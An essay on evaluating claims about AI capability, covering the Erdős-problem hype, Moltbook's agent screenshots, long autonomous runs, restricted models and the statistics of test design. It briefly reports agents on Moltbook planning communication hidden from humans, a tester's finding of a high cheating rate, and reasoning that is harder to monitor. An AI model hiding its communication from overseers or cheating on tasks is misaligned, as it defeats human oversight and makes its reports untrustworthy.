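A café owner whose model has checked ten folders of invoices correctly can't rule out that it fails on one in four. Even this limit on the failure rate holds only if the owner counted every attempt from the first and future folders resemble those already checked.

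Published streaks of success are much less informative because users choose which results to post. A model that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ten successes in a row. If 1.2 billion people each gave it ten tasks, about 1.2 million of them would see it succeed at all ten, and some would post the result.

### GPT-5 and the "unsolved" Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had produced results on ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called Weil's claim "a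 dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney say in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that they gave the model a link to each problem, or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the site listed the problem as open. They explain that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one. Weil's "found" could mean "located" or "worked out", and "previously unsolved" made readers think of the second.

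The search was still impressive. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the supporting work was in another paper, in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. The paper that settled problem 515 did not mention Erdős or his question. Sawhney and Sellke also solved an eleventh problem, number 848, by combining a new idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from commenters on the site. So the experiment did not support the claim that spread, but it did support a claim about finding literature and a smaller one about new mathematics.

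Other people made the same mistake later. At Christmas 2025, the student Kevin Barreto announced that an AI had solved problem 333 on its own, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully reviewed collection of open problems, had to drop one whose answer was already in the literature.

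Soon after the October episode, AI did help solve open problems. In January 2026 Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1946. In November, as Liu records, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and released it in a form that a computer can check.

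### Counting the failures too

These successes prove that such results are possible, but calculating a success rate requires a count of all the attempts. In a study led by Google DeepMind, researchers ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures listed as open and reported progress on 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that eight of the 13 were existing solutions that the model had located, and that nobody had checked whether all 700 problems were really open, so 13 in 700 is not a valid success rate. A later DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the nine came from only seven problems, four of which were unambiguously solved.

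Adamczewski and Bloom ran a controlled evaluation in response to the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Bloom chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 conjectures to prove or disprove. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other models resolved none.

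By the rule of three, a model that fails on all 68 problems could still have a success rate of about 4% on similar ones, which is higher than Astra's 3%. The scores alone therefore don't show that Astra is better, but repeated runs provide evidence that it is. Adamczewski and Bloom had Astra retry the two problems it had solved, and it succeeded in six of six attempts at one and four of four at the other, each time for less than $300. A model with the same ability would very likely have solved at least one of them, but the other four models solved neither.

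The repeated runs also show that a single success can mislead. Astra solved two other problems in only one of three attempts each. Someone who saw only the successful attempts could not tell these problems from the one it solved in all six attempts.

### Moltbook's screenshots

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People give an agent a personality and instructions, and it posts and comments. Within days, screenshots showed agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and planning to talk where humans couldn't read their messages. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

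Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into the three most viral screenshots about private communication. Two were linked to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

The number of agents was misleading too. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million users.

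In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the agents' activity was prompted by people. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, but a person can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.5.

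| Result | Li's interpretation | Share of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Mostly autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

Li also traced six viral themes to the first agents that posted about them, and none of these agents was clearly autonomous. One theme, agents talking about "my human", came from wording in the site's instructions.

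The 54.8% is much less certain than it looks, because irregular timing doesn't require a person. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of posting each time. No human is involved after the setup, yet its expected result is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95. A technical fault or a change in the site's rules could easily push it above 1. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) traced three big shifts in posting and commenting to changes in the site's instructions for agents in a larger study, *Form Without Function*. One of these changes, in March, halved the number of daily posts.

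Li's main check is also ambiguous. A security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, and every agent had to be reconnected. Li found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, and concluded that agents with attentive owners came back first. But Li also reports an unusually high share of autonomous agents over the first few days and attributes it to their resuming before the human-operated ones, which contradicts the first explanation.

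Better timing data wouldn't show who was responsible for the content of an agent's posts. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may be promoting Crustafarianism because its owner told it to.

The agents probably wrote some of the posts without being asked, but even those are weak evidence of general intelligence. Language models are trained on a lot of science fiction about machines with secret languages, and on Reddit threads in which people ask to continue in private, so a narrow text generator would be quite likely to write such posts.

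### Seven hours of work and an 80-minute time horizon

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model had worked on a programming task for the Japanese company Rakuten, "running independently for 7 hours". Yusuke Kaji, a manager at Rakuten, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the model had "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours". However, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 80 minutes.

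Rakuten's seven hours and METR's 80 minutes can both be true. The first is how long the software ran, and the second is how long a person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. If Anthropic had run the same model at half the speed, the job would have taken 14 hours, but the model would have been no more capable. Neither Anthropic nor Kaji said how long a programmer would have needed for the job.

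Both could be true even if a programmer had also needed seven hours. METR put the model's 80% horizon at about 20 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon of about 80 minutes. This fits the simple curve from the earlier example, in which the chance of success is *h* / (*h* + *t*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a human needs. For a seven-hour task, that is 80 / (80 + 420), or 16%. If customers tried ten such tasks, the chance of at least one success would be 83%, and a company would naturally quote the customer who had it.

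A later case study on Anthropic's website, apparently about the same run, reports that Kenta Naruse, the engineer in charge, wrote no code during the seven hours but "provided occasional guidance". Even a short hint, such as "you're editing the wrong file", could save a run that would otherwise have failed. Rakuten would have to publish Naruse's messages to support a claim that the model worked independently. The account is still good evidence that Opus 4 could keep working usefully for hours with a little help.

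### When users noticed that Claude had got worse

In early August 2025 people began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. They turned out to be right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three technical faults:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
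- From 25 August, a configuration error made some models occasionally choose very unlikely words or characters. A few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply.
- Also from 25 August, a change to the way Claude picks its next word triggered a hidden bug in other software, so the most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Anthropic fixed the faults during September. Its own evaluations had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Random variation in scores would also have made the first fault hard to detect while it was small. If a healthy model solves 70% of the tasks in a 500-task test, its score will vary by chance by about four percentage points in either direction. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests, with one request per task, can lower the score by at most 0.8 points.

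Users were in a better position because there were so many of them, sending so many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 50 requests has a one in three chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic found that about 30% of people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The misrouted requests also came in clusters, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed none, and both groups could be reporting accurately.

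Bayes' rule explains why Anthropic took weeks to act on the complaints. Some users always think a model has got worse, so they post "Claude seems stupid today" almost as often when everything is working. A Thai greeting in an English answer is very unlikely unless something is broken, so a handful of such reports is strong evidence of a fault. Specific complaints also helped with the repairs. After engineers found the third fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same pattern, and reversed the change there too.

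Users couldn't tell from a bad answer whether the cause was a deliberate saving or a bug. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. The complaints did establish that something had changed, which was enough to justify an investigation.

### Turning one report into a test

The café owner says the model can learn a newly invented card game from its written rules. That claim is worth testing, and a test could go like this.

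1. The owner records the exact model version, the date, the settings and every prompt. The harness matters too, including any web search, and so does the memory feature, because the model might remember the game from an earlier chat. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a chat product combines a language model with hidden instructions and other parts, so the result belongs to the whole product.
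2. Before anyone plays, the owner writes down a prediction and publishes it with a date. It might be that the model will win at least 70% of its games, and significantly more than a comparison system. The owner also decides in advance what happens if the model makes an illegal move or the connection fails.
3. People who don't know the owner's prompts invent new games and keep them off the internet. The owner settles the wording of the prompt on a few spare games and leaves the others untouched.
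4. An older model plays the same games against the same opponents. Some people who have just read the rules do so too, to provide a human baseline.
5. Everyone plays through a screen, so that opponents and referees don't know who or what is making the moves. Blind grading matters more where the marks depend on judgement. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI on mathematicians' own unpublished problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions double-blind, with two or three experts on each.
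6. The model plays every game several times with different cards, starting from a fresh conversation.
7. The owner publishes all the results, including the losses, the crashes and any game that somebody abandoned.

Fixing the rules in advance is most useful when it is tempting to count a result that breaks them. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main run, GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom had used a stand-in price to calculate the cost of each attempt. At the model's real price, this attempt cost $405, which was over the $300 limit, so they left it out of the score and reported it separately.

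The owner also needs to know how many games to play. For a comparison between two systems, the approximate number for each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two systems' true chances of winning a game.
- 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%.
- 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there.

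If the older model wins 50% of its games and the new one wins 70%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, which rounds up to 91.

| Older model's chance of winning | New model's chance of winning | Games needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 90% | 17 |

A small difference between models takes a very large test to detect, but an owner who says the new model is "miles better" should be able to check that in an afternoon.

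The formula assumes that each of the 91 results comes from a different invented game. Inventing fewer games and playing each several times would be easier, but a model that misunderstands a rule will probably lose that game every time, so repeats add less information than new games. The usual correction multiplies the number of plays by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of plays per game and ρ, from 0 to 1, is how strongly results from the same game resemble each other. With five plays per game and a ρ of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the owner would need about 200 plays per model, spread over 40 invented games.

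If the new model wins as predicted, the owner can claim that it learns invented card games more reliably than the older one does. But a model that was good only at card games would pass the same test, so the result would add little support to the claim that the new model can learn any kind of task. To test that claim, the owner would need to repeat the procedure with other kinds of unfamiliar task, such as translating into a made-up language or running a simulated machine without a manual, and choose them before seeing which ones the model is good at.

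## Checking claims about models that outsiders cannot use

The café owner can't run the card game test without a model to play against. But some of the strongest claims of 2026 are about models that only their developers and a few selected people could use. Those people were often employees, business partners or testers bound by confidentiality agreements. Outsiders have to rely on what they report, on results that can be checked without the model, and on what the developer publishes.

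Releasing a model lets outsiders check only some claims about it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on the public model. At launch, the public model refused to write such attacks, so customers could not have checked the score by repeating the test.

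### What people with access can tell outsiders

On 30 November 2026, Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, wrote on X that he had seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result. He said the result appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026).

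Kobeissi is well qualified to judge whether a code-breaking result is important. The claim about prompting is harder to judge from a paper, because someone would have had to record the failed prompts, the hints and the reasons for choosing that problem. An outsider with neither the paper nor the model could only consider Kobeissi's expertise and how much his reputation would suffer if he were wrong.

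Confidentiality also makes silence hard to interpret. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, learned that an AI system had proved a conjecture he had co-authored, but he had to keep the proof secret for several weeks. Anyone who took the lack of news during that time to mean that AI couldn't prove the conjecture would have been wrong. A partner who finds a restricted model disappointing may also have to keep that secret.

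### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Some results are hard to find but easy to check. A US standard adopted in 2000 contains a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures. Each was derived from a "seed", an arbitrary 20-byte number. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation, so some people suspected a hidden weakness. The best available story, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

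Faridi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to check it. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives enough detail for others to do the same. For the curve called P-256, the check goes like this:

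1. Start the generator, drand48, with the number 871696354. This is how a computer records 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, in seconds since the start of 1970.
2. Split its output into groups of 20 bytes.
3. Compare the 1,842nd group with the published seed. They match.

Readers don't have to trust Anthropic or use its model to be sure that a match like this can't be luck. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so trying 10,000 groups for each second gives about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds, so an unrelated seed would have a chance of less than one in 10³⁶ of being among the candidates. The same method also produces the seeds of the other curves in the set that Valsorda checked.

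The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good reason why the others are missing, but he calculates that the gap leaves far too little freedom for anyone to have chosen a secretly weak curve.

As with Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the check doesn't show how reliably Claude solves such problems. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the bounty, but Valsorda doesn't describe how they and Claude divided the work, what it cost or whether earlier attempts failed. Leaving out the joke may also have helped, because the joke had sent human searchers in the wrong direction. The joke story is also a reason to be careful with testimony, since it supposedly came from the people who had made the seeds.

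### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the company's research system found the proof while running a non-public Anthropic model.

The conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits (each 0 or 1) and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is how much the value changes when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example:

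*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when *x*₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 / 2, or 0.02. The conjecture says that, however many bits there are, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the polynomial's value and *d* is its degree. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

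PSI's system also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), which is about a different proof, explains that people still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. If the Lean statement had allowed the minimum influence to shrink as the number of bits grows, it would have been easy to prove and Lean would have accepted the proof, but it wouldn't have implied the result about quantum computers.

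In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson admits that he hasn't yet understood the proof himself. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. An attempted proof of the conjecture in 2019 looked promising but turned out to be wrong.

The experts' independence also matters. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan checked the Lean version. But according to Aaronson, Halverson was one of the project's leaders. Four other researchers, who had proved a special case in August, provide better independent evidence. They knew the problem well and have written their own explanation of the proof.

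Much less is known about the search than about the proof. In its paragraph on the run, PSI reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, but doesn't mention earlier runs, the cost or how much people guided the system. PSI then tried the system on related open problems, but the paragraph doesn't give a success rate for them. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to PSI's harness rather than the model, so the result doesn't show what the model could do without the harness.

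People can still exaggerate what a certified proof means. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum speedup, as Aaronson and Ambainis had conjectured, and doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers. But Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, told his 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead".

### Other results that don't require trust in the developer

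In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another that breaks a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Outside cryptographers could examine both attacks immediately. Matthew Green, one such cryptographer, published *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) the next day, while the model was still unreleased.

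Some checkable results are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof of a more general version of the hypothesis takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. People can still check the much shorter statement of the theorem, and Lean can check the proof.

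Sometimes a rival company reaches the same result. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture on 23 November and that OpenAI released one later the same day. The conjecture is that computing the permanent, a certain function of a table of numbers, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. The companies proved different lower bounds on that number, so they probably used different arguments. This is good evidence that more than one company's systems can do such work, though both companies chose which successes to announce.

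### What OpenAI disclosed about its Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI published much more about its search for the Navier–Stokes proof than PSI did about its own run. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the search began on 1 September, after the company heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. These are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI set an internal model to work on all the Millennium Prize problems that were still open, and on a few other problems.

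| Question | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work |
|---|---|
| How many attempts? | Many groups of agents, with about 10,000 agents in the successful group |
| How long did it take? | About 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to write and check it in Lean |
| How much output did it take? | About 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) for this problem and 300 billion for all of them |
| How did people help? | They chose the problems, moved agents between them and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups |
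| What about the other problems? | The agents also solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI moved agents away from the other Millennium problems |

The last row doesn't give a failure rate. OpenAI cut short its work on the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked more promising, so we can't tell what would have happened with the same effort.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Willison estimates that the output for all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the output for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The internal model's real cost could be quite different, but an ordinary user shouldn't expect a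 similar result from one conversation.

The agents also had help from earlier human work. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to think such problems could be solved.

One possible source of help is in dispute. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on closely related problems for most of a year and had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Only someone with access to OpenAI's training records could settle this.

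The proof itself has passed Lean's check. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". The proof shows that a fluid's speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows. It doesn't show that this would happen without the force. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

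### Outside testers: access against independence

Outside testers can try a restricted model on tasks they choose, which people who have only a proof or a press release cannot do. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning from OpenAI. OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness and answers to questions about risk.

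In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

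I find METR's account credible, partly because METR volunteered these limits and published results that were awkward for OpenAI, including the high rate of cheating. The larger problem is that readers might never hear about a report that a company blocked. If companies blocked only the worst reports, the published ones would make restricted models look safer than they are, even if everything in them was true. Testers could reduce this problem by announcing each evaluation before it starts, so that people could ask about missing reports.

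METR also depended on OpenAI for some of its evidence, such as other benchmark scores and descriptions of incidents inside the company. METR points out that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a tester doesn't get from a few weeks of querying the model.

METR had only a limited window to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was too strong for most of METR's tasks, and a short window leaves little time to build harder ones. Anthropic may also have changed the model afterwards, so METR's estimate could be too high or too low for the version that partners later used.

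Government testing could give outsiders more protection if the agency controlled both the tasks and the publication of the results. NIST's planned programme would at least keep the test data hidden from developers. But its first tasks are narrow, so a good score wouldn't show that a model had general intelligence.

### System cards, launch tables and staff polls

Developers know the most about their own models, and they often publish a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known risks. Even detailed and accurate information can be hard for outsiders to check. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 40.9% on the company's "Internal Data Science Tasks", compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence of progress, but outsiders can't judge how difficult or varied the tasks are without seeing them.

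A launch table can also mislead even when its numbers are accurate. OpenAI's table includes ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI discloses only in a footnote that Astra ran with different settings.

A company's unfavourable results about its own model deserve more weight, because it has less reason to exaggerate them. OpenAI admits in its announcement that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%.

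Some system cards also report polls of staff who have used the model. METR notes that the polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, while the Slack poll for Mythos had 130. If half of 18 randomly chosen employees said that a model could replace a junior colleague, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all employees who think so would run from about 26% to 74%. With 130 respondents, it would run from about 41% to 59%.

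Surveying more people reduces random error but not the biases they share. Employees may own stock in the company, have helped to build the model, or be more willing to answer when they are enthusiastic. They also know what the company hopes to hear. METR suspects that some of Anthropic's respondents overestimate their gains from AI by including tasks they would not have done without it.

METR recommends asking about the value of people's work instead of its speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people who do the work. It also suggests attaching real consequences to some answers. In METR's own survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR would like to repeat the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month.

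### Why abilities shown by different models don't add up

A claim that an AI system is general needs evidence from that one system. Suppose one model finds the café's duplicate invoice, another learns the daughter's card game and a third works out why the coffee machine keeps tripping the fuse. AI can then do all three tasks, but nobody has shown that any one model can do more than one. Combining the achievements of several models to claim that one is general is a pooling error, and it is easy to make with restricted models because the public often learns only the company's name.

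OpenAI's achievements of September 2026 are a good example, as the AGI Society noticed.

| Achievement | System |
|---|---|
| Found the Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 agents running an internal model |
| Wrote the proof in Lean and verified it | GPT-6 Astra |
| Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra with a harness that preserves its reasoning |

Crediting all three to Astra would wrongly credit it with a mathematical discovery. Turning an existing proof into Lean code is difficult, but different from finding the proof. The internal model is also hard to treat as one fixed system, because OpenAI was still training it and switched the agents to a newer version during the work.

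OpenAI describes the internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", so it would probably do well on ARC-AGI-3 too. But a stronger model isn't always better at everything. In OpenAI's launch table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 2.5 percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5 on two coding benchmarks, DeepSWE and FrontierCode Main. Those differences may be chance, but they show why a newer model needs to be tested, even on tasks its predecessor did well on.

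A company could reasonably claim that several models working together form one general system. It would then have to test the same combination, with the same harness and budget, on every kind of task. For example, if a team of 10,000 agents spends millions of dollars on a proof, that same team would also have to learn the card game.
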